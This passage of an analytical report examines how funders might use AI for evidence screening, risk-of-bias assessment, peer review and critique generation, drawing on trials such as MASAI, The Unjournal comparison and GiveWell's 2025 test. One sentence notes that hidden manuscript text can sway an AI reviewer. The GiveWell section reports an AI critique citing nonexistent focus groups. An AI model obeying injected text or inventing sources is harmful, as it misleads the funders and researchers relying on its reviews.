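Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, is more cautious. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng explains how it will test AI tools against its usual methods in about 15 review updates. The project, called CESAR, will drop a screening tool if its estimated sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. A tool that found 33 of 40 eligible studies (82.5%) would pass the first test but fail the second. A tool that found 36 of 40 would probably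 pass both, but one that found 180 of 200 would fail the second, even though both found 90%, because the larger sample gives a narrower confidence interval.

The limits for extracting data are stricter. CESAR will drop a tool that finds less than 92% of the data or makes major errors in more than 3% of cases. As with screening, it also has a tighter second limit for each. Flemyng says researchers have not agreed on what counts as good enough. For now, Cochrane advises reviewers who use any tool based on a language model to either check its output or test the tool within their own review. The reviewers remain responsible for the result.

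### Judging how far to trust a study

After screening, reviewers assess each study's *risk of bias*, the chance that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting have distorted the result. For a trial of vitamin A, they would check whether the researchers assigned children to the two groups at random and reported every outcome they measured. Good practice requires at least two trained people to assess each study and agree on an answer, so an AI could replace one or both of them.

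The Norwegian Institute of Public Health designed a test of how closely ChatGPT's assessments of trials match those of human reviewers, according to Springer Nature Communities' *From COVID Crisis to ChatGPT*. The institute had begun using machine learning when health authorities needed to know within a week whether to close schools, but a full review took 12 to 24 months. For the test, its researchers planned to take one trial from each of 100 randomly chosen Cochrane reviews. They would use 25 of the trials to find the instructions that brought ChatGPT closest to the human reviewers, then measure agreement on the other 75.

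Keeping the 75 trials separate matters because researchers who adjust their instructions until the answers match will overstate how well the AI does on new trials. The institute also published its plan in advance. Other teams mostly did not, and they have reported results ranging from excellent to very poor agreement. When the researchers described the project, they had their results but had not yet published them.

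The test will be informative but not decisive. If ChatGPT agrees with the reviewers on 80% of the 75 trials, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 89%. Agreement is also different from accuracy, since the reviewers may be wrong when ChatGPT disagrees with them. A funder that wants to know whether an AI can replace one of two assessors would also need to know how often two people agree.

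### Replacing one of two radiologists

The best-tested division of this kind is in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly allocated 105,934 women to either this standard reading or a system in which an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

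*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the figures for cancers found and workload.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
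| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a screening that did not detect them and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the best sign of what screening missed. The trial aimed to show that the AI system would not raise their rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with the AI system, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim but did not show that the system reduces interval cancers. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups.

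Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was about 81% with the AI (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55)) and 74% without it (5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76)). About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women, and the rest from the fall of about 0.2 in interval cancers. Interval cancers fell by much less than cancers found at screening rose, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them earlier may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. A real benefit is more likely, according to the European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

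Dropping the second reading for every woman would have cut the workload by 50%, so the trial got most of that saving while keeping a second radiologist for the mammograms most likely to show cancer. This worked because the AI sorted the mammograms well. In a later comparison using past mammograms, the version used in the trial gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. But both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so most of the cancers that radiologists had missed would still have had only one reader, even with the newer version.

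The trial cannot separate the effect of changing the number of readers from that of the AI's help in detecting cancers. It also did not test leaving any decision to the AI alone, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It supports replacing one of two expert readings, so the AI substitutes for radiologists' time at this step. That may not reduce the need for radiologists overall. England launched a trial with nearly 700,000 women in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), but the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* warns that AI will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

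A funder could copy the design by asking one expert to appraise most studies and two to appraise those an AI flags. But it would have much less evidence that the AI had flagged the right studies than the Swedish researchers did, because they had more than 100,000 cases and learned within about two years which women had developed cancer.

### Screening health proposals

MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises, has tested AI on a task much closer to what funders do. Its staff used to screen every application, rejecting about half before outside judges saw the rest. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) took 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to Solve's 2024 challenge on health equity and asked 72 experts and 156 non-experts, mostly business students, to screen them.

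Screeners checked five criteria. Solve's staff regarded three as objective: whether the product had reached the prototype stage, addressed the challenge, and relied on technology. They regarded the other two as subjective, namely whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside judge's time. GPT-4 scored each proposal on each criterion and recommended passing those that scored at least 75% on all five. The researchers chose this threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, because Solve wanted to reject more than half of the proposals. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48.

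Each person screened proposals with a timer counting down from two and a half minutes, under two of three conditions: no AI help, GPT-4's recommendations, and GPT-4's recommendations with a written explanation. The table shows how often their decisions matched GPT-4's.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI help | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
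| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

GPT-4's explanations made no clear difference to whether screeners agreed with it when it recommended passing a proposal or rejecting it on an objective criterion. When it recommended rejection on a subjective criterion, explanations persuaded more screeners to agree, and had about the same effect on experts as on non-experts. The explanations therefore had the most influence on subjective criteria, where screeners had least reason to trust GPT-4, judging by their own unaided decisions.

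Screeners who agree with GPT-4 do not necessarily choose good proposals. Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with outside judges' ratings and found that people who saw only the recommendations picked better proposals than people who also saw explanations or people who had no AI. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than people without it, and that adding explanations made no improvement. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a 2026 version found that only recommendations without explanations helped, and that explanations led people to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have passed. In all three versions, people who saw only recommendations did better than people without AI,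 and none found a benefit from adding explanations.

Lane and colleagues suggest letting an AI filter proposals on objective criteria and having people judge the subjective ones. Their experiment did not test this, because people still decided every case. Its results are also a reason for caution, because when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on an objective criterion, people without its help passed it 41% of the time. They may have been rushed or lenient, and screeners told the researchers that people often give proposals the benefit of the doubt. But whether a product counts as a prototype can also be a matter of judgement, and with an automatic filter nobody would be checking for mistakes.

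The AI may replace expertise even when people make all the decisions. Boussioux said in the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat* that people who knew nothing about the subject could evaluate proposals as well as experts with the AI's help. A funder could then hire cheaper screeners. He also said that the AI did not make evaluation faster, which is unsurprising because every screener still had to assess every proposal under a time limit.

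In *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, MIT Solve has since reported that an AI screening tool it built for its own use halved screening time without reducing quality. Solve says it received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, which would have taken over 190 hours to screen by hand.

Under the deferral rule, such a saving is worth little if people are better at spotting good proposals. Screening one application by hand took about four minutes, or $6.50 at $100 an hour. If wrongly rejecting a good proposal costs $10,000, a person should read an application whenever doing so cuts the chance of that mistake by more than about 1 in 1,500. But early screening is difficult for people too. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), a study of 959 proposals to a national research programme, points out that screeners, unlike peer reviewers,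 work with limited time and incomplete information. If a person cannot do better than the AI in four minutes, the rule assigns the application to the AI, however much a mistake would cost.

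## AI and human experts reviewing the same research

Researchers test AI reviewers against experts, whose own judgements often vary widely, because nobody later learns a study's true quality. A funder that wants to know whether to trust a trial of vitamin A, for example, has to ask people who know the field. In cancer screening, by contrast, doctors eventually learn which women had cancer, so researchers can count how many cancers an AI helped to find.

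In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS measured how much expert reviewers disagree by having two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. An AI that accepted as many papers as one committee, but agreed with it on only half of them, would therefore have matched that committee about as well as the other committee did.

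### Agreement as a benchmark

*Inter-rater agreement* is how closely two experts agree when they assess the same item independently. If two experts' ratings of a set of studies have a correlation of 0.4, and an AI's ratings also have a correlation of 0.4 with each expert's, the AI agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other. This is a better benchmark than perfect agreement, which the experts don't reach either, because a funder mainly needs to know whether the AI could serve as an additional expert.

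Agreement between human experts is a benchmark that an AI can exceed. Suppose each expert's rating is the study's quality plus an error, and the errors are unrelated. The correlation between two equally good experts, ρ, is then the share of the variation in their ratings that reflects quality. A reviewer who knew the quality exactly would have a correlation of √ρ with each expert, which is 0.63 when ρ is 0.4. An AI can therefore agree with experts more than they agree with each other by making smaller errors than they do. But it could also do so by sharing their biases, for example if it and the experts all overrate well-written papers, and agreement alone cannot show which has happened.

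The comparison becomes unfair if researchers compare the AI with an average of several experts. Averaging cancels some of the experts' individual errors, so an average is easier to agree with than one person. If an AI's ratings have a correlation of r₁ with each expert's, their correlation with the average of k experts is:

r₁ / √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k]

If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.4 with each other and the AI's ratings correlate at 0.4 with each expert's, the AI's correlation with the experts' average is 0.48. The AI appears to outperform the experts, even though it agrees with each of them only as well as they agree with each other. To make the comparison fair, researchers multiply the AI's correlation with the average by √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k], where k is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between them. This turns 0.48 back into 0.4.

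### GPT-5 Pro as an extra evaluator

In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5 Pro's reviews of economics and social science papers with paid human evaluations from The Unjournal, where Reinstein works. The Unjournal's evaluators rate each paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, where 80 means better than 80% of recent serious research in the same area. The researchers gave GPT-5 Pro the same papers and guidelines in a single prompt. The model had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving its ratings, and it could not look anything up.

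Both the experts and GPT-5 Pro rated 45 of the papers. On overall quality, GPT-5 Pro's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.517 with the experts' average. That average covered only about 1.9 experts per paper, and adjusting for this reduces the correlation to 0.444. The correlation between pairs of experts was 0.432, so GPT-5 Pro agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did.

This result is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.66 for the experts' correlation and from 0.26 to 0.70 for the model's unadjusted correlation. The paper also reports human agreement as 0.432 in its tables, based on 37 papers, but as 0.38 in a chart of 45 pairs of evaluators. The lower figure would put the model slightly ahead of the experts.

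The experts come out well ahead on another measure, the Pearson correlation, which uses the distances between papers' ratings as well as the papers' order. A rank correlation uses only the order. The Pearson correlation was 0.565 between experts but only 0.342 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average, even before any adjustment. Klotzbücher and colleagues found that the model gave more middling ratings to papers that experts rated very high or very low. Compressing all the ratings in proportion would not have changed the Pearson correlation, so the low figure suggests that the model missed how unusual some particular papers were. A funder might care most about those papers, because a study that experts consider very weak should have little influence on its decision.

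GPT-5 Pro's ratings were 6.4 points higher on average than the human experts' ratings. This doesn't affect a ranking, and a funder could subtract 6.4 from each rating. But a funder that trusted every study rated above 75 would trust too many if it didn't make this adjustment.

Agreement varied widely between criteria. Klotzbücher and colleagues publish an adjusted figure only for overall quality, but the same formula gives approximate figures for the other six criteria.

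| Criterion | Two experts | GPT-5 Pro and one expert, adjusted | GPT-5 Pro's average difference from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.43 | 0.44 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.33 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.45 | +4.5 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.22 | +9.6 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.36 | +7.9 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 | 0.33 | +6.1 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.09 | −17.0 |

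The model did relatively well on two criteria where experts hardly agreed with each other, advancing knowledge and global relevance. It may have come closer than a typical expert to the average expert view, although with so few papers this could be chance. It did slightly worse than a second expert on claims and evidence, the criterion most relevant to whether a funder should believe a study. The experts' ratings on open science were unrelated to each other, so they can't be used as a benchmark for the model.

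The model may also have had an unfair advantage, because the papers date from 2017 to 2025 and its training data may have included discussions of them. The prompt told it to ignore prior information about a paper's authors and publication history, but nobody can confirm that it did. On the other hand, a more elaborate process might do better than a single prompt. Text hidden in a manuscript can sway an AI reviewer, which gives funders another reason not to rely on its rating alone.

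A test in another field gave a similar result. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer is an AI system calibrated on reviews from a machine-learning conference. Its scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers' scores agree with each other, according to work cited in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a paper on finance and accounting.

### Scientists who graded each criticism

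Two reviewers can give a study similar ratings for very different reasons. Both might give a vitamin A trial 60 out of 100, one because too many families dropped out and the other because the researchers measured deaths badly. A funder needs to know about both problems. Klotzbücher and colleagues found that AI criticisms included nearly all of the experts' main concerns for some papers but missed important ones for others. But they tested this on only 14 papers, and used the same model, GPT-5.2 Pro, to write the criticisms and to judge whether they matched the experts' concerns.

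Kim and colleagues studied criticisms on a much larger scale and had experts judge them. They used 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Each paper's submitted version and human reviews were public. Three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the submitted versions. They could open supplementary files, run code and search the web, except for the publisher's sites. Each could give at most five criticisms per paper.

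The researchers divided the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. Over 469 hours, 45 scientists judged whether each criticism of a paper in their own subfield was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column below gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

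| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the top-rated human reviewer but spent less of their reviews on minor points. GPT-5.2's higher significance more than made up for its lower correctness. The other two models' overall scores did not differ significantly from the top-rated human's. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the top-rated human's for 49% of the papers.

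A higher share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were useful, but the top-rated human reviewers made roughly twice as many useful criticisms in total, because human reviewers made about nine criticisms each and the AI models about four. The limit of five criticisms might have raised the AI's share by making it leave out its weaker points. A later experiment with GPT-5.4 suggests that this effect is small. Raising the limit from 5 to 15 doubled the number of criticisms, and the share that passed all three tests stayed at about 95%, although an AI rather than a scientist judged them.

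The scientists often disagreed about the criticisms too. When two of them judged the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct and 60% of the time on how significant it was. Much of the agreement on correctness could be due to chance, since two people who each called 90% of criticisms correct at random would agree 82% of the time. The AI models' advantage depends on significance, where the scientists' raw agreement was lowest.

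The scientists who assessed the reviews most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading the authors' code. GPT-5.2 noticed that a physics paper's equation did not match its algorithm, and the scientist assessing that review said they rarely read code because it takes too long. The most common complaint was that AI reviewers did not know what a field considers normal. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis, but papers from the CERN laboratory rarely do. AI reviewers also complained that information was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air pollution study for failing to correct a known bias, although the study devoted seven lines and an equation to correcting it.

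Some of the complaints about norms may matter less to a funder than to a journal. If a field routinely accepts small samples or unpublished data, a specialist may not object to a study that has them. A funder about to spend $10 million because of that study may still prefer the outsider's objection.

### What a second or third reviewer adds

Kim and colleagues also examined how often different reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. On average, 26% of one person's criticisms also appeared in another person's review, and 27% appeared in one AI review. Replacing one of several human reviewers with an AI would therefore reduce the variety of criticisms only slightly.

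Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% matched nothing in any human review. The scientists judged 82% of these new criticisms to be correct and 48% to pass all three tests, so about one in eight AI criticisms was both useful and new. At four criticisms per review, adding an AI to the human reviewers would contribute about one useful new point for every two papers. If an AI review costs $5, in line with Klotzbücher and colleagues' estimate of several dollars, each useful new point would cost about $10, and someone would also have to spend time picking it out from the other criticisms.

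AI reviewers repeated each other much more than human reviewers did. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each from another, 21% of the pairs from two AI models made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the human reviews were about twice as long, and longer reviews produce more pairs that do not match. If two reviewers share half their criticisms, 12.5% of pairs match when each makes 4 criticisms (2 of 16), but only about 6% match when each makes 8 (4 of 64). Length would therefore account for roughly a twofold difference, so AI reviewers still appear to have repeated each other about three times as much as people did.

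One AI reviewer reproduced 27% of the human criticisms and all three together reproduced 46%, so the second and third added only about 10 percentage points each. If their findings had been statistically independent, the total would have been 61%. Even reviewers working separately would probably fall short of that, because they would all tend to find the obvious problems. For 83% of the human criticisms, the three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper, but they often said something different about it.

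Similarity also reduces the value of averaging ratings. Suppose the correlation between any two people's ratings is 0.43, as in The Unjournal's data, and the same is true between a person and an AI. Suppose also that the correlation between two AIs is 0.8, an invented figure. If c is the correlation between reviewers of the same kind, the average rating of n of them has this correlation with quality:

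√0.43 / √[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n]

| Number of reviewers | People only | AIs only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Ten AIs do worse than two people, even though each AI is as good as each person, because averaging cannot remove errors that the AIs share. One person and one AI reach 0.78, the same as two people. Adding a second person would raise that to 0.83, but adding a second AI would leave it at 0.78. A funder that can afford only one expert per study should therefore add one AI and spend any extra money on a second expert. More AI reviews may still be worth buying because they are so cheap, but they are a poor replacement for an expert's independent view.

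If ten funders use the same model to review a study, they may all miss the same flaw, whereas ten experts would probably notice different things. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, mentions a related worry that widespread use of AI reviewers could make scientific thinking more uniform.

Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are "complements to, not substitutes for" human reviewers, meaning that AI reviewers add something to a human panel but cannot replace it. In the economic sense, though, their results suggest that the two are partial substitutes. One AI review contains 36% of the useful criticisms a person would make, and three contain 59%, so a human review adds fewer new points once the funder has the AI's. AI might still make the human review more valuable, for example by checking the code and statistics so that the expert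 has more time for questions only a specialist can answer. Kim and colleagues did not test this, because their human reviewers worked separately from the AI.

### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

Six months after The Unjournal comparison, a Harvard working paper, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), reported a much more one-sided result. It used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help academics improve their papers before submitting them to journals. The experts read the whole paper and write at least one and a half pages of suggestions. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

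The comparison covered 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts, written between 2019 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice. In the "matched" version, it had the same instructions as the experts and no other tools. In the "tuned" version, it had instructions written for an AI and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each human review with the AI's without being told which was which. AI judges can favour whichever text they see first, so GPT-5.5 compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times.

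The tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner. One of the paper's charts appears to show 134 wins, as EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out. GPT-5.5 also rated the reviews on up to seven areas, such as methods, weaknesses and use of sources. The AI averaged 8.7 out of 10 and the experts 6.0, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026). The gap was largest for sources and for figures and tables, which many experts did not mention. Without web access, Claude won only 62% of the comparisons on sources.

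King and Worthington tested several other explanations. Claude won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. When Claude rewrote the human reviews in an AI's style while keeping their arguments, none of them won. When GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript, the AI review still won at least 132 comparisons. The matched version scored about the same on manuscripts from 2022 or earlier as on those from 2025 and 2026, which suggests that having the older papers in its training data did not help it much.

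The researchers also checked whether the reviews' claims about the manuscripts were true. An AI model compared each claim with the text and marked it as wrong if the manuscript contradicted it, as when a reviewer complained about a missing test that was in the paper. The model marked 152 of 956 human claims as wrong (16%) and 57 of 1,039 claims from the matched AI reviews (5%). The researchers rechecked 90 of these decisions by hand and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly marked Claude's claim as an error.

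Human judges supported the result less decisively. Three former journal editors each compared the same 10 pairs of reviews, without knowing who had written them, and chose the AI's in 26 of 30 judgements. 新智元 reports that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time and with each other 80% of the time. The 87% adds no evidence that GPT-5.5 is a good judge. GPT-5.5 almost always chose the AI's review, so the figure is just the share of the editors' judgements that favoured the AI. The editors' agreement with each other is also weak evidence, because three people choosing at random, each picking the AI's review as often as one of the editors did, would agree about 77% of the time. The editors clearly preferred the AI's reviews overall, but 10 pairs are too few to show whether they could tell when a human review was better.

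Erz (2026) collects other criticisms in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. An AI devised the areas on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, few of the manuscripts were qualitative, and the editors may not have known the subjects well. Erz still believes AI models are excellent at reviewing papers and has used them on drafts for years. King and Worthington helped to create and run rapidPeer, but a finding that AI beats its reviewers does not benefit the service.

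### Why the studies point in different directions

In both King and Worthington's study and Kim and colleagues' study, the best AI reviewer did better than good human reviewers on an overall measure of quality. King and Worthington's results suggest that AI can replace expert reviewers. Kim and colleagues also asked what the human reviewers had noticed and the AI had not, and they argue that AI should work alongside experts.

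An AI review can win every comparison with expert reviews and still miss useful points that the experts make. Suppose an AI makes nine useful criticisms of a study, an expert makes six, and three are the same. A judge who has to choose one review will prefer the AI's, but the two reviews together contain twelve useful criticisms. Claude could have won all 134 comparisons even if every human review contained an important point that Claude had missed. King and Worthington did not count such points, so their results show which review a funder should choose if it can have only one, but not how much it would lose by dropping the other.

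Earlier comparisons fit this explanation. King and Worthington describe two from 2026 that seemed to conflict. In 119 reviewed articles from the journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The first comparison measured the variety of points, while the second used editors' ratings of review quality.

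A newer model could also explain part of the difference, since King and Worthington used Claude Opus 4.8 and Kim and colleagues used Opus 4.5. But the models in between show little progress at finding what experts find. Kim and colleagues turned their data into an automated test, in which Opus 4.5 found 38% of the useful human criticisms and Opus 4.7 found 39%. GPT-5.4 found 27%, fewer than GPT-5.2's 32%, although more of its own criticisms were useful. Newer models may be writing better criticisms without covering more of what people notice. Opus 4.8 could still have been a bigger improvement than Opus 4.7.

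The choice of judge probably matters more. Kim and colleagues used scientists from the paper's subfield, who could recognise that a complaint about a CERN paper was out of place. GPT-5.5 may have the same gaps in specialist knowledge as the AI it was judging, and the editors compared the reviews without reading the manuscripts. A confident, well-written criticism that did not fit the field's norms could therefore have counted in the AI's favour. The check for false claims would not have caught it, because nothing in the manuscript would contradict it.

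The two studies disagree about who makes more mistakes, possibly because they defined errors differently and gave the AI different amounts to read. In Kim and colleagues' study, 92% of the top-rated human's criticisms were correct, compared with 82% to 86% of the AI's. In King and Worthington's study at Harvard, the AI made about a third as many errors as the experts. Kim and colleagues' scientists could reject a criticism for any reason that made its main point wrong or unclear, while King and Worthington counted as errors only claims that the manuscript contradicted. The AI's task was also easier in the Harvard study, where it read a single manuscript. The *Nature* papers in Kim and colleagues' study came with an average of more than five supplementary files, and usually code, and the AI reviewers sometimes lost track of what they had read.

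The rapidPeer experts were paid and had clear instructions, which should have made them harder to beat than ordinary journal reviewers. The quality of the human reviewers therefore does not explain the difference.

### Helping authors and helping funders

The rapidPeer experts were trying to help authors improve their drafts and had been told not to focus on whether a paper was good enough to publish. Turner (2026) therefore argues in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the result applies to helping authors, not to helping editors decide what to publish. King and Worthington likewise say they did not study acceptance decisions or whether authors' revisions improved their papers.

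A funder's position is closer to an editor's than to an author's. An author benefits from twenty suggestions about methods, tables and missing references, and a judge who scores a review on seven areas will reward one that covers them all. A funder reading a trial of vitamin A may need only one fact, for example that another charity gave the comparison group supplements halfway through. A review that mentioned only this fact would score lower than a thorough review that missed it, but it would be far more useful to the funder because it could change the decision.

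Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers can help with decisions too. The artificial intelligence conference AAAI-26 added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, both authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones at identifying technical errors. However, funders need to know about more than technical errors, and these ratings don't measure whether the reviews led to better decisions.

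The Unjournal's ratings come closest to what a funder would use. On them, the AI did about as well as an additional expert, and its clearest weakness was at the extremes. A more direct test would use studies that other researchers have since tried to replicate. Some of a funder's staff would read the AI reviews, some the human reviews and some both, and all would then predict which findings held up. If staff who read both predicted no better than those who read only the AI reviews, the human reviews would have added nothing to those predictions, even if they contained many original points.

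## The cost of checking AI output

An AI can produce a list of criticisms in minutes for a few dollars, but a funder still has to find out which are right. In Kim and colleagues' study, most of the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct, but scientists spent 469 hours judging them and the human reviewers' criticisms. When AI makes candidate findings almost free, expert time limits how many can be checked.

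### GiveWell's trial

GiveWell sometimes "red teams" its research, which means deliberately looking for ways it could be wrong, but it doesn't have enough staff to do this thoroughly for every programme. Between May and September 2025, it tested whether AI could help in six areas of its grantmaking. Staff tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and found ChatGPT the most consistently useful. GiveWell describes a process with four steps:

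1. ChatGPT searched the academic literature and wrote an overview of it.
2. Staff gave a model this overview, GiveWell's published report on the programme, and internal documents such as transcripts of calls with experts. The model drafted 20 to 30 critiques without filtering them.
3. The model checked whether GiveWell's report already covered each critique, estimated how much the critique could change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and selected about 15.
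4. Researchers who worked on the programme read the selected critiques and decided which to investigate.

Collecting the documents and running the prompts took about 15 minutes of staff time, and reading the critiques took about an hour.

| Area | Critiques | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | About 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treating acute malnutrition | About 25 | 2 | 1 |
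| Syphilis screening and treatment | About 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | About 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Bed nets | About 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Three sets | 3 | 0 |

In the first five areas, 14 of about 85 critiques (16%) were worth investigating, in line with GiveWell's overall estimate of about 15%. Only six of the 14 were new to GiveWell. Its staff had already thought of the other eight, although the documents they gave the model did not mention them. A reader on an online forum suggested that the model might have learned these points from GiveWell's public writing during training, but GiveWell replied that it had not published them.

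One of the most useful critiques concerned GiveWell's estimate of the effect of malnutrition treatment, which was based on children's weights when they entered and left a programme. Children enter when their weight is especially low, and measured weight varies with hydration and measurement error, so some would have weighed more the next time even without treatment. GiveWell agreed that its estimate was probably too high and began looking for a better method.

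Many of the other critiques were based on misunderstandings of GiveWell's work. Some were about the reliability of data that its models do not use. A researcher who knows the models can dismiss such a critique in seconds, but someone who doesn't might spend an hour on it.

Invented sources made checking harder. In one critique, the AI warned that free chlorine dispensers could discourage local officials from investing in piped water, and cited focus groups held in Kenya and Malawi in 2024. GiveWell found no sign of the focus groups, and the AI could not substantiate them. But the concern was plausible, and GiveWell decided to look into it. A researcher who rejected every critique with a false citation would have missed this concern, so staff had to check the idea separately from its source.

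Asking for many citations at the start made the critiques worse. Staff instead asked for sources afterwards, and only for critiques that seemed credible. This also saved them time checking sources for the rest.

The tool helped most where researchers had published a lot that GiveWell's staff had not yet read. On syphilis, it found studies new to the staff, although their own later review found others it had missed. It rarely raised anything new about bed nets, which GiveWell had studied thoroughly, and it did not work well for malaria vaccines, which had a smaller published literature. As with the averaging formula earlier, the AI's usefulness depended on how much information it had that the experts lacked.

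### The price of a useful critique

If a report contains 15 critiques and 15% are useful, it has about 2.25 useful ones. At 75 minutes of staff time per report, each useful critique takes about 33 minutes. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that newer models had raised the useful share to about 30%. That would give 4.5 useful critiques per report, at about 17 minutes each. If staff time costs $100 an hour, the cost of a useful critique would fall from about $56 to $28.

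Critiques that were new to GiveWell took more time to find. Checking the first five areas in the table would have taken about 375 minutes and produced six such critiques, or about one every 63 minutes.

More generally, let p be the share of items that are useful, V the value of a useful item and c the cost of checking one item. Checking is worthwhile when:

p × V > c

In GiveWell's trial, reading one critique took about four minutes and cost about $6.67. With 15% of critiques useful, each useful one had to be worth more than $44 to justify the reading, or $56 including setup time. This is a low threshold for a large funder, since a critique with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a $1 million grant 10% more effective is worth about $100.

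However, V is the value of an unconfirmed lead. The 75 minutes covered deciding which critiques to investigate, and investigating them can take much longer. If following up a lead costs $500, the lead has value only if the expected benefit of following it up exceeds $500. GiveWell did not expect the critiques to lead to major changes in its grants.

The forum reader pointed out that a funder should also consider what else its staff could do with the time. If a researcher reading the literature finds a useful criticism every 25 minutes, checking the AI's critiques is a worse use of time when 15% of them are useful, but a better one when 30% are. GiveWell had not carefully compared these two uses of time. One staff member thought the tool was worth using for syphilis and family planning but not for bed nets or vaccinations, and expected a first pass with AI to be worthwhile in almost all areas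 by the end of 2026.

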